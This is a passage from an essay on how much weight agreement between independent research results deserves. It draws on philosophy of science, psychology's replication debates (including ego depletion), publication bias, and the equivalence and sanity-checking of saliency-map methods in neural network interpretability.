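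Wimsatt knew that $c$ is often higher. He called agreement between methods that only seem independent "illusory robustness", and gave the example of biologists' long debate over group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups of organisms over others, as well as some individuals. In 1978 Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of group selection. Nearly all implied that it would rarely matter, although their assumptions differed and both supporters and sceptics had built them. Yet in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, group selection overpowered individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

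Wade found that the models agreed because of five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, which leaves out the more powerful source of selection. Wimsatt traced the assumptions to a shared habit of treating a group as just a collection of individuals. This habit could lead modellers to the same mistakes even if they did not copy one another or want the same answer. It took an experiment that did not depend on these assumptions, rather than a comparison of the models, to settle the matter.

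In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober based a general objection on this weakness. Levins's procedure requires the models to share a core assumption, so they cannot be fully independent, and if the core is false they may all agree on a false result. Orzack and Sober also objected that deriving a result from several models provides no new evidence about the world. According to Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis*, they regarded robustness as a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances.

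Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni replied in 2010 that agreement between economic models protects against error because it shows that a result does not depend on particular false assumptions. Harris, another philosopher of science, considers the assumptions behind their argument implausible. Lehtinen accepts that agreement between models provides no direct evidence, but argues that real models have many other results, and evidence for those can indirectly support the shared result. In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), Lehtinen claims that agreement strengthens these indirect links but does not by itself make the shared result highly probable.

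Orzack and Sober's complaint about evidence applies only weakly to a team that trains an SAE on a new network, because the team collects new data. It applies more strongly to agreement between toy models, whose designers choose the features in advance. Orzack and Sober's other complaint, about a shared core, applies in both cases. For example, the two SAE teams both used a sparsity penalty.

A failure to agree can be more informative than agreement, as Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) note in their review of the debate. Bacteriologists once saw a bag-shaped structure, the mesosome, in electron microscope pictures of bacteria. It appeared only with some ways of preparing the sample, so they concluded that the preparation had created it. Ten more laboratories using the original preparation would have seen mesosomes too.

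### When varied evidence confirms less

Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* that two different instruments do not always support a claim more strongly than one instrument used twice. In their model, an instrument checks a consequence of the hypothesis, something more likely to occur if the hypothesis is true. The instrument is fully reliable with probability $r$. Otherwise, it gives a positive report at random with probability $a$, regardless of the facts.

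They give an example in which the hypothesis starts at 0.5. The consequence occurs with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, and both $r$ and $a$ are 0.2. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the hypothesis to 0.80. Two positive reports from separate instruments raise it only to 0.77. In general, when both reports concern the same consequence, separate instruments are better only if

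$$(1-a)(1-r) < \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

Here the left side is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so two positive reports from a single instrument are stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments. Two positives from the same instrument are also good evidence that it is reliable, because a random instrument would produce them only 4% of the time. With separate instruments, there is only one report as evidence of each instrument's reliability.

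In their model, a second positive report can also lower confidence in the hypothesis. Suppose a single instrument checks two different consequences of the hypothesis, both rather unlikely even if the hypothesis is true. Suppose also that the instrument is probably unreliable and, if unreliable, tends to give positive reports. The second positive report then mainly suggests that the instrument gives positive reports whatever it checks. A feature-scoring method that hardly ever gives a bad score would be such an instrument.

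The finding about separate instruments depends heavily on the assumption that an unreliable instrument gives random answers. Some errors are not random, such as those from a broken thermometer that always reads 20 degrees or a bug in an analysis program. In the example, suppose that an unreliable instrument gives the same answer every time, with a 0.2 chance that this answer is positive. A second report from the same instrument then adds nothing, so the probability of the hypothesis stays at 0.65, while positive reports from two separate instruments still raise it to 0.77. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, concluded more generally that the case for varied evidence recovers if unreliable sources are systematically biased. But he also compared intermediate degrees of independence and found that more independence does not always bring stronger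 confirmation.

Claveau's version usually fits interpretability better. Rerunning the same code with a new random seed can expose a result that came from noise, and Bovens and Hartmann are right to value repetition, but only for that purpose. The flaws that worry critics of interpretability, such as a misleading score or a sparsity penalty that distorts every feature, would produce the same kind of error on each run.

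### Ruling out rival explanations

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, the philosopher Jonah Schupbach argues that a new method adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement, and that independence is the wrong thing to look for. The claim under test should lead us to expect the same result from the new method, and the rival should lead us to expect a different one.

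His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen grains moving in water. He first suspected that the unusual shape of that plant's grains caused the motion, so he tried pollen from other plants, and the motion continued. The cause might still have been a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin could argue that the cause had to be motion within the liquid, as Einstein's theory of molecules implied.

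Brown's experiments were not independent in Wimsatt's sense, because two trials with different pollens in the same water, under the same microscope, could have gone wrong for many of the same reasons. But each trial changed the one thing that a particular rival explanation relied on. A twentieth kind of pollen would have added so little because earlier trials had already ruled out the explanations it could rule out.

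Schupbach also calculates how much support a claim gains when a rival explanation is eliminated. If the two can't both be true, the gain depends on how plausible the rival was beforehand and how well it explained the earlier results. Eliminating a far-fetched rival adds little, and so does eliminating one that explained those results poorly.

In the invented example with $c = 0.2$, the shared flaw is a strong alternative explanation for the successes. After two successes, the probability that the method works is 0.56, and the probability that it doesn't work and the flaw is present is 0.41. Suppose the third team uses a different scoring program, which the flaw can't affect, and is misled only with a separate probability of 0.125. If the team succeeds, the probability that the method works rises to 0.89, whereas a third success with the old program would have lowered it to 0.52. If the team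 fails, the probability drops to 0.23. The experiment is worth doing because either result would change the probability considerably.

Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account has trouble with some kinds of agreement. She considers mathematical models that make incompatible assumptions about the same system, such as climate models with different treatments of clouds. If two models show some property, the fact that the real climate has it explains their agreement only if both models are good enough to detect it, and not by luck. If only one treatment of clouds can be adequate, that explanation is unavailable. If the difference between the treatments doesn't matter, both models were bound to agree, and no rival explanation predicts that they would differ. Neither case provides the pair of competing explanations that the account needs.

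Harris illustrates the two cases with a murder investigation. In the first, exactly one person in a room saw the crime, but the detective does not know who. If everyone separately names the same suspect, the witness must have named him too, so the agreement is useful evidence even though the others were only guessing. In the second, either everyone in the room saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all promised to give the same answer, so the detective learns nothing more after hearing the first one.

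This is a fair objection to Schupbach's account as a complete theory of agreement, and the first room has a counterpart in interpretability. Suppose one method assumes that a network stores features as directions, another assumes that it stores them as clusters, and both find the same feature. If one assumption is right and the method built on it is sound, the feature is probably real, even though the other method succeeded by luck. But Harris accepts that Schupbach's account can work well for agreement between experiments, which is what most convergences in interpretability involve.

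### Judging a case without the probabilities

Nobody knows the prior probability that a new interpretability method works, or the values of $c$, $g$, $r$ and $a$. Wimsatt's formula requires an error rate and assumes independence, which is usually what is in dispute. The models of Bovens and Hartmann and of Claveau can support opposite conclusions about whether to repeat a test or change the instrument, depending on how unreliable instruments behave. They show that variety isn't automatically valuable, but a team can't use them to decide which experiment to do next.

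Schupbach's account can be used without numbers. The first step is to list the ways the first team could have got its result if the method did not work. The next is to check whether each of these explanations would also have led the second team to the same result. If it would, the second success does not help rule it out. If it would probably have made the second team fail, the success is evidence that the method works, and it is stronger evidence if the explanation was plausible to begin with.

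In the 2023 SAE papers, Anthropic's success showed that the readable features didn't come from a peculiarity of the Pythia models, but they could still have come from a flaw in the readability score that both teams used. A third team that applied the same score to another language model would add very little evidence, even if it worked carefully and had little contact with the other two.

Numbers are still useful for checking intuition. One can calculate how likely a shared flaw would have to be to make the second success worthless, then judge whether the real chance could plausibly be that high. In the invented example, the threshold is about 0.23, so someone who thinks a common scoring method has a one-in-four chance of misleading everyone should give the second team's success no weight.

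A list of rivals can only include explanations that someone has thought of. The chemists who agreed on the wrong structure for ferrocene could not have listed the right one. Schupbach's calculation allows for unknown alternatives but doesn't show how probable they are. That is a reason to change the model, the data and the measure of success together in some studies, even if no known rival requires it. Such a study may fail for reasons nobody expected, and the team will then have to change these things back one at a time to find out which of them the original result depended on.

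## Deciding what kind of replication a rediscovery is

Psychologists disagree over direct replication, which repeats a study closely, and conceptual replication, which tests the same claim in a different way. Their dispute also matters for interpretability, because two teams that reach a method at the same time have rarely repeated each other's procedure.

For a long time psychologists did little of either. *Psychology, replication & beyond* (Laws, 2016) cites a survey in which about 1% of psychology articles were replications, and only 18% of those were direct. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported on its attempt to repeat 100 studies from three major journals. Of the original studies, 97 had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repetitions did, and the repetitions' effects were on average about half as large.

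### The case for repeating a study exactly

A direct replication needs to recreate only what researchers currently believe is necessary to produce the effect, according to *Making Replication Mainstream* (Zwaan, Etz and colleagues, 2017). If nothing in the theory implies that nationality matters, a study of students in Michigan can have a direct replication in Japan.

Direct replication is mainly useful for catching flukes. A small study can find an effect by chance, and researchers can make this more likely, often without realizing it, by trying several analyses and keeping the one that works. When journals prefer positive results, dozens or even hundreds of conceptual replications, which test the same theory with different experiments, can support an effect that seems to vanish once someone carefully repeats the key experiments. Zwaan and colleagues say this has happened several times,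 in reply to some psychologists who trust a theory even without direct replication if many different experiments support it, because they doubt that flawed studies could produce so much apparent support.

In *The Value of Direct Replication*, Simons argues that any competent researcher should be able to obtain a reliable effect by using the same procedure with enough participants. He considers direct replication by several laboratories the only way to verify that an effect is reliable.

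When a repetition fails, defenders of the original study often say that the context was different. Zwaan and colleagues agree that context can matter, but ask how the original researchers could have predicted an effect that depends on conditions nobody can specify. If the effect appears only at a certain time of the semester and only when the experimenter wears a lab coat, the first team was no more likely than the second to hit on that combination. They want anyone who blames the context to test that explanation in a new experiment.

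The Many Labs project, in which 36 research groups each repeated the same 13 studies, gives them some support. According to Laws, ten of the effects replicated consistently, and the results varied more between effects than between groups.

### The case for changing the procedure

Crandall and Sherman (2016), in *On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress*, argue that a successful direct replication mainly increases confidence in a procedure, while a successful conceptual replication increases confidence in the theory behind it. They give the speed of light as an example. In the 1670s the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io came earlier when the Earth was closer to Jupiter, and he concluded that light takes time to travel. He repeated his observations for years without convincing critics, who had other explanations for the timing.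 Opinion settled only after 1729, when James Bradley calculated a similar speed from a slight apparent movement of the stars, which was not open to the same doubts as Io's eclipses.

Exact repetition can also preserve a mistake. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm published an experiment on how people's preferences change after they make a choice. Other laboratories repeated it for half a century before Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that its design, which all the repetitions shared, undermined the random assignment of participants.

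James Stoner found in 1961 that people favoured riskier choices after a group discussion. Psychologists studied this "risky shift" for years with his materials, which happened to encourage risk. Moscovici and Zavalloni used different materials in 1969 and found that discussion makes a group more extreme in whichever direction it already leans.

Stroebe and Strack (2014), in *Alleged Crisis and Illusion of Exact Replication*, add that repeating a procedure may not test the same idea. In a 1959 experiment, women had to read obscene words aloud as an embarrassing initiation into a group, a task today's students might find funny. In another case, an American team reported that students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, and a Belgian team could not reproduce the result. Stroebe and Strack suggest that the French translations, or Belgian ideas about old people, may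 not have brought slow walking to mind, though they admit that this is speculation. They argue that little can be learned from a failed replication unless the researchers check separately that the procedure had the intended effect on participants.

Both pairs of authors accept that exact repetition is right for some purposes, such as testing whether a particular treatment works.

Stroebe and Strack's worry hardly applies to interpretability, because a published language model has the same weights ten years later and responds to the same prompts in the same way. A team can rerun a method on exactly the network that the original team studied, often within days, so a direct replication takes little work and is fairly easy to interpret. But a misleading scoring program is much like the flaw in Brehm's experiment, and an exact repetition would use the same program again.

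### Doubts about the distinction

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, think the debate over what counts as replication focuses too much on procedures. They call a study a replication if a result that agrees with an earlier claim would increase confidence in it and a result that disagrees would reduce that confidence. Copying the original procedure is useful when nobody knows which details matter, because a failure is then harder to dismiss.

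By this definition, many conceptual replications are not replications. Nosek and Errington call them generalizability tests, because researchers would treat a failure as showing, at most, a limit on where the claim applies. They suggest that anyone planning a study ask whether a contrary result would make them lose confidence in the claim.

Researchers may classify a replication differently once they learn which conditions matter. Otto Loewi showed with frog hearts that a nerve acts by releasing a chemical. Later attempts to repeat the experiment failed until researchers realized that the season mattered. Loewi had used winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs respond much less to the chemical. The failed attempts had looked like replications, but they tested conditions in which the effect is hard to see.

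In *Why Replication Is Overrated* (2019), the philosopher Uljana Feest doubts that either kind of replication achieves what its supporters hope. She discusses the claim that listening to Mozart improves performance on intelligence tests. Suppose an experiment with a fast Mozart piece in a major key finds such an effect. Repeating it exactly can show that the result was not random error, but it can't show whether the cause was Mozart, the key or the speed. A conceptual replication might use another Mozart piece, but this assumes that the two pieces share whatever caused the effect, and nobody knows yet what that is.

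Later findings can therefore show that an apparent conceptual replication was not one. The 2023 papers on task vectors and function vectors seem to replicate each other if both kinds of vector capture the same thing inside a model. If someone showed that they capture different things, the papers would no longer count as replications of each other, although both sets of results would still hold. Feest concludes that much of this work is better described as exploration. That description fits a young field, but exploratory results can still agree or disagree, and readers still have to decide how much weight to give the agreement.

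Irvine (2021), in *The role of replication studies in theory building*, compares two studies by how far they depend on the same causal steps to reach their results. This is more useful than counting how many parts of the design have changed, as some classification schemes do. One such scheme lists seven parts, and Irvine objects that a study may change all seven and still reach its result through the same steps, while another may change one and reach it through very different steps. In the 2023 SAE papers, for example, the teams made different choices between tied and untied weights, but both used the same kind of loss. Removing a feature and measuring the model's predictions relied on different steps from scoring the feature's readability.

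Irvine warns that judging this requires a fairly good theory of what is being measured, and theory is often weakest where a replication would be most welcome. She borrows the example of Henri Victor Regnault, who found in the 1840s that air thermometers gave more consistent readings than mercury ones. He recognized that this consistency did not prove that air thermometers measured temperature correctly.

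### Successes that count and failures that do not

Pashler and Harris raised the main objection to conceptual replication in 2012. Researchers count a successful conceptual replication as support for the theory, but they can blame a failed one on the new procedure and leave it unpublished, so the evidence can accumulate only in the theory's favor.

The objection has a firm basis in probability theory. Let $W$ be the claim that a method works, and let $S$ and $F$ be a success and a failure in the next study. The current probability of $W$ must equal the average of its probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely that result is:

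$$P(W) = P(S)\,P(W \mid S) + P(F)\,P(W \mid F) .$$

If a failure would not change the probability that the method works, a success cannot change it either, so anyone who would excuse every failure cannot count the successes as evidence.

But the two changes do not have to be equally large, as Nosek and Errington also note. The hypothetical method from the earlier calculation has a 0.30 probability of working, and it succeeds with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.3 if it does not. Suppose a changed procedure has an even chance of being a poor test, meaning that its result does not depend on whether the method works. The effect on confidence depends on whether a poor test usually produces a success or a failure.

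| The changed procedure | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly a good test | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Perhaps a poor test, which would always fail | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Perhaps a poor test, which would succeed 80% of the time | 0.38 | 0.16 |

If poor tests always fail, a success is as convincing as ever, and it is reasonable to take a failure less seriously. Many psychology experiments are probably like this, since a manipulation that doesn't affect the participants will usually produce no difference between groups. This partly justifies the asymmetry that critics complain about.

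In interpretability, a poor test often succeeds, because people find plausible meanings for arbitrary directions and a powerful probe can learn the task itself. This situation is closer to the last row, where a success raises confidence only to 0.38 and a failure is stronger evidence. Interpretability researchers therefore have less excuse than psychologists for dismissing failures.

Crandall and Sherman reply that people can explain away a failed direct replication too, as happened with the study of slow walking. They want journals to publish failed conceptual replications and researchers to test new procedures beforehand, so that a failure is harder to blame on the procedure. In interpretability, a team can test its method by first running it on artificial data with known features. This is good advice, but it helps only if the team runs the check before it knows the main result.

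### Ego depletion

The psychological theory of ego depletion shows how far a field can go wrong when it relies on conceptual replications. In the 1990s Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control tires with use, like a muscle. In the standard experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control while another does an easier version, and then both groups do a second demanding task. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task.

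The evidence for ego depletion once looked excellent. A 2010 meta-analysis, *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control*, combined 83 studies containing 198 separate tests. On average, the groups differed by 0.62 standard deviations ($d = 0.62$), a medium-sized effect by psychologists' conventions. The studies had used many different tasks, so the theory seemed to have passed many conceptual replications.

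Carter and McCullough then reanalysed the data and found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as would be expected if small studies that found nothing had stayed unpublished. To correct for this, they estimated what an extremely large study would have found. According to *Cognitive Reserve?*, a 2024 review, the correction removed the effect and even slightly reversed it. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a further analysis that used stricter criteria and included unpublished studies. That analysis found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardized test. Corrections based on study size are uncertain because small studies may differ from large ones in other ways, so new experiments were needed.

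Twenty-three laboratories tested 2,141 participants in 2016 under a single protocol that the organizers had publicly registered in advance. One group responded to the letter "e" under complicated rules and the other under a simple rule, and both groups then did a second task. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* reports a combined effect of $d = 0.04$, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The interval includes zero and excludes anything near 0.62, the estimate from a 2010 meta-analysis. The organizers were not hostile to the theory. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) point out that they had done the 2010 meta-analysis themselves.

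Their title quotes the reply of Baumeister and his collaborator Kathleen Vohs, who had called the project a misguided effort. Dang (2016) objected more specifically that the replication had changed the letter task. In Baumeister's original version, participants first get into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then have to resist it when the rules change. The text is also poorly printed and hard to read. The 2016 version kept the complicated rules but left out the habit-building stage and the poor print, so it may not have tired anyone's self-control.

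This objection to the experiment is reasonable, but it does little to defend the theory. The 198 earlier tests used a wide variety of tasks, many of which didn't involve crossing out letters, and their successes counted as support for the theory. If a small change to one task can make the effect disappear, those successes are hard to explain.

Vohs and her colleagues published a larger test in 2021, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Each laboratory used one of two procedures meant to strain self-control, so defenders of the theory could not easily say that outsiders had chosen the wrong task. The planned analysis gave $d = 0.06$, which was not statistically significant. The data were about four times as likely under no effect as under the modest effect the team had expected. When the team included participants its rules had excluded, the effect was 0.08 and significant, and it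 seemed larger in people who reported more fatigue. A small effect may exist, but 0.08 is about an eighth of the 2010 figure.

Using a variety of tasks had not protected psychologists from error, because studies that worked were easier to publish, and this bias affected nearly all the results. The 2016 test removed the bias but left its procedure open to dispute. The 2021 test was more convincing because a leading supporter of the theory ran it and had committed to the analysis in advance. It also meets Nosek and Errington's definition better than most of the 198 tests did, since either result would have changed what reasonable people thought.

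### Classifying a rediscovery

Simultaneous rediscoveries in interpretability mostly resemble conceptual replications, since the teams usually differ in model, data and procedure. But nobody planned them as replications or agreed beforehand what would count as failure. Suppose Huben's team had found no readable features in 2023. Anthropic's researchers could have attributed the failure, perhaps correctly, to Huben's team training its SAEs on far less data than Anthropic had. Since a failure would have been only weak evidence against the method, the success deserves less credit than a successful planned replication would.

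Something like this happened with task vectors. Todd's team got poor results by adding a whole layer's state to a new run, whereas Hendel's team got good results by overwriting the new run's state instead. Nobody seems to have treated Todd's poor result as a failed replication, and the difference in procedure is a good reason not to treat it as one. But the two papers' successes also came from different procedures, and readers still counted those as agreement.

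Five questions help to classify such a case:

1. What exactly do both results support? State the claim precisely enough that either team's result could have contradicted it.
2. Did the later team keep everything that researchers think is necessary for the result? If it did, the study is a direct replication, even if the team wrote new code.
3. If the team changed something important, which possible errors did the change remove? Follow Irvine and look at what could have produced a false success, not at the number of changes.
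4. Would a failure have lowered confidence in the earlier result? If so, the study is a conceptual replication. If people would only have concluded that the method has limits, it is a generalizability test.
5. Did anyone commit to that answer before seeing the result? If not, treat the answer with suspicion, because it is easy to say afterwards that a failure would have mattered.

The table applies them to four cases.

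| Case | Kind | What a failure would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| The June 2023 repetition of Conjecture's experiment on artificial data | Direct replication | A serious problem, since the correct features were known |
| Li and colleagues' use of Hendel's procedure on Gemma 3 | Mainly a generalizability test | A limit on which models or tasks the method suits |
| The SAE papers by Huben's team and Anthropic | Unplanned conceptual replication | Some doubt, with the size of the training data as an excuse |
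| The papers by Hendel's and Todd's teams | Unplanned conceptual replication of a shared finding | Little, because the procedures differed so much |

The second case shows why the labels matter. When Li and colleagues found that task vectors worked poorly for counting, they looked for why counting might be different, which was a sensible response to a test of generality. It would be less sensible to treat every such failure as a limit on the method's scope while treating every success on a new model as confirmation.

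The fourth question calls for judgment, and it is hard to judge well when you already know that both teams succeeded. One remedy is to describe the later study's design to a researcher who has not seen its result and ask what they would conclude if the study failed. Another is to look for what the team wrote before it had results, such as a project proposal or a forum post. If the team said beforehand that unreadable features would count against superposition, its success deserves more credit.

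### Failures that nobody published

A rediscovery can also look more impressive than it is when other teams have tried the method, failed and published nothing. Suppose ten teams try the invented method and their errors are independent. As before, each reports a success with probability 0.8 if the method works and 0.3 if it does not. Only the successes are published, and a reader comes across two of them.

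If a team succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least two of $n$ teams succeed is

$$B(p) = 1 - (1-p)^n - np(1-p)^{n-1} .$$

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of no successes and of exactly one. If ten teams try a method that does not work, these are 0.028 and 0.121, which leaves an 85% chance of at least two successes. If the method works, at least two are practically certain. Because the reader would be likely to see two successes either way, seeing them should raise the probability that the method works only from 0.30 to 0.34. If only two teams tried and both succeeded, that probability should rise to 0.75.

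| Teams that tried | Chance of at least two successes if the method works | Chance if it does not | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

These figures apply to a reader who knows only that at least two teams succeeded. A reader who knew that exactly two out of ten had succeeded should be almost certain that the method does not work, because a working method would rarely fail eight times out of ten. When the failures go unreported, readers therefore miss strong evidence against the method.

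Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, give a general formula of this kind for any number of studies and successes. In one of their examples, a claim starts with one-to-ten odds of being true, and a study of a false claim has a 5% chance of a positive result. Three positive results are enough to make the claim at least 70% likely if there were ten studies, but six are needed if there were 50. They emphasize that replication increases confidence properly only if researchers report all their results.

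Hidden failures weaken the evidence less when the tests are stricter. If a method that doesn't work had only a 5% chance of passing each team's test, instead of 30%, two successes among ten teams would raise the probability in the invented example to 0.83. Convergence between teams that used demanding controls can therefore still be evidence that a method works, even with a fair number of unpublished failures.

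Applying this requires an estimate of how many teams tried. One can ask authors, supervisors in training programmes and maintainers of shared code, and search forums and code repositories for abandoned projects. Any such count will be too low, but comparing two incomplete lists can help to estimate how many attempts both missed. Suppose a survey finds 12 attempts, a search of repositories finds 10, and 6 attempts are on both lists. The search found half of the attempts that the survey found. If it also found half of all attempts, then its 10 imply a total of about 20. This assumes that being on one list does not make an attempt more likely to be on the other. Well-known projects are probably on both, which would make 20 too low.

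A rougher way to estimate the number of attempts is to work backwards from the successes. Two successes suggest two or three attempts at an 80% success rate and about seven at a 30% rate. This doesn't show which rate is right, but it gives a starting range. If the method would still look good after seven attempts, the exact number doesn't matter much.

The relevant attempts also include those within a team. A researcher who tries ten layers and reports the best has had ten chances to be misled. Testing the chosen layer on new data, as Hendel's team did, removes much of the bias from picking the best layer, but it does not help if the team would have dropped the project had no layer worked.

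More published successes can partly make up for uncertainty about the failures. Yang and colleagues' list suggests that at least six papers found something like a task vector at around the same time. With the invented success rates and independent errors, at least six successes would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.90 if 10 teams had tried, but only to 0.42 if 20 had.

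## Testing whether the agreement comes from the method itself

Even when every failure is on record, methods can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. They may perform the same calculation under different names, or mostly reproduce their input. Both happened with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered. From 2013 on, separate groups kept proposing new procedures for computing these maps, and the results often outlined the same bird or digit. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) noted that maps from different methods looked "surprisingly similar" and worked out the conditions under which they must be similar.

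### Ways to compute a map

Let $S(x)$ be a network's score for one answer, such as "dog", and $x_i$ the value of one pixel. The gradient method uses $\partial S/\partial x_i$, which is large if a small change in the pixel would change the score a lot. Gradient times input multiplies this by the pixel's value, which makes the picture sharper:

$$x_i \,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} .$$

A pixel may already have pushed the score as high as it can, so that its gradient is near zero although it mattered. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient while the image fades in from a baseline $\bar{x}$, often an all-black picture:

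$$(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the output. It gives the output neuron a relevance equal to its score, then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ji}$ to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is the constant (or bias) that neuron $j$ adds, the relevance of $i$ is

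$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{\sum_{k} z_{jk} + b_j}\, r_j .$$

The ε-LRP version adds a tiny number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The "Rescale" form of DeepLIFT follows the same scheme but splits up differences from a baseline run instead of the raw contributions.

Guided Backprop changes how the gradient passes back through ReLUs, the most common nonlinear function in image networks, which output $\max(0, z)$. The ordinary gradient becomes zero at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided Backprop also sets negative gradient values to zero at each ReLU, which produces unusually clean outlines. GradCAM makes a coarser heat map by combining the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighting each by how strongly the score depends on it. Guided GradCAM multiplies that heat map by the Guided Backprop image.

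### When two methods are one formula

Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the slope of each nonlinear function $f$ is replaced with the ratio $f(z)/z$. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, ε-LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input, apart from the tiny ε. If the network also has no biases, DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero gives the same result.

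A single neuron with two inputs shows how this works. Let $S = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2 + b)$, with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$. The table gives the values each method assigns to $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Method | No bias ($b = 0$, score 4) | With a bias ($b = -2$, score 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |
| Gradient times input | 6 and −2 | 6 and −2 |
| ε-LRP | 6 and −2 | 6 and −2 |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 6 and −2 | 3 and −1 |
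| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 6 and −2 | 3 and −1 |

Without a bias, ε-LRP divides the score of 4 in the proportions 6/4 and −2/4, giving 6 and −2. Integrated gradients agrees because the neuron is on along the whole path from the baseline to the input, so the gradient never changes. With a bias of −2, the neuron switches on only halfway along that path, which halves the average gradient. The two results then differ only by a factor of two. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so the pictures would look identical. In a larger network, the factor can vary from neuron to neuron, so the pictures can differ too.

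Suppose four teams each apply a different one of the last four methods to the same ReLU network without biases and publish matching maps. All four methods compute the same map on such a network, so the results would match whether or not the map helped explain the network. The second, third and fourth results therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 and add no evidence that the methods work, though they do help check the code for bugs. This is an extreme case of Orzack and Sober's worry about models that share a core assumption.

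Whether two methods are equivalent depends on the network, so researchers have to check the conditions for each one. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave no meaningful maps when the nonlinear functions were sigmoids, which output 0.5 at zero. By contrast, all the methods they compared must agree on a network that behaves linearly. One of their networks, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, came close to this, with each word adding to the score regardless of its context. The agreement on that network even included occlusion, which sets one input at a time to zero and measures how much the score changes.

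Later work unified more methods, but more loosely. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, showed that fourteen methods all compute a weighted sum of the effects a feature has alone and the effects it has in combination with others, but with different weights. In one of their examples, a network's score for "study room" rises by 3 if there is a book in the picture and by another 2 if the book appears with a desk and a lamp. With all three present, the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, splits the joint effect equally and credits the book with about 3.7. Occlusion credits the book with 5, since removing it removes both effects. Occlusion also credits the desk and the lamp with 2 each, so the credits add up to 9 even though the score rose by only 5.

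Two methods can therefore share a framework but use different formulas. Occlusion and the Shapley value can disagree when features interact, so if they pick out the same object in a network where features do interact, that is some evidence that the methods work. If the features don't interact, the two methods have to agree, so their agreement isn't evidence.

### Maps of untrained networks

Methods with different formulas can produce similar maps because the maps reflect the input image rather than what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed two randomization tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the new map with the original. They did this cumulatively from the output layer down, and also for one layer at a time with the others left intact. In the second, they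 shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network memorised the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

The researchers ran the tests on Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare how pixels rank by importance, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compared local patterns of light and dark, and the fourth compared the directions of edges.

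Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and GradCAM passed the tests. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed the weight test because their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers had random weights. In the label test, Guided Backprop's map changed but still marked most of the digit as relevant. GradCAM's pass depends somewhat on how similarity is measured. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's did.

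Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network, the bird in the input image was still visible in the maps, and the rank correlation between the original and randomized maps stayed high with signs ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost at once. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a digit on a black background, for example, the product is zero at every black pixel whatever the gradient is, so the digit stays visible. Someone who compared the maps only by eye would have missed that the network's contribution to them had changed completely.

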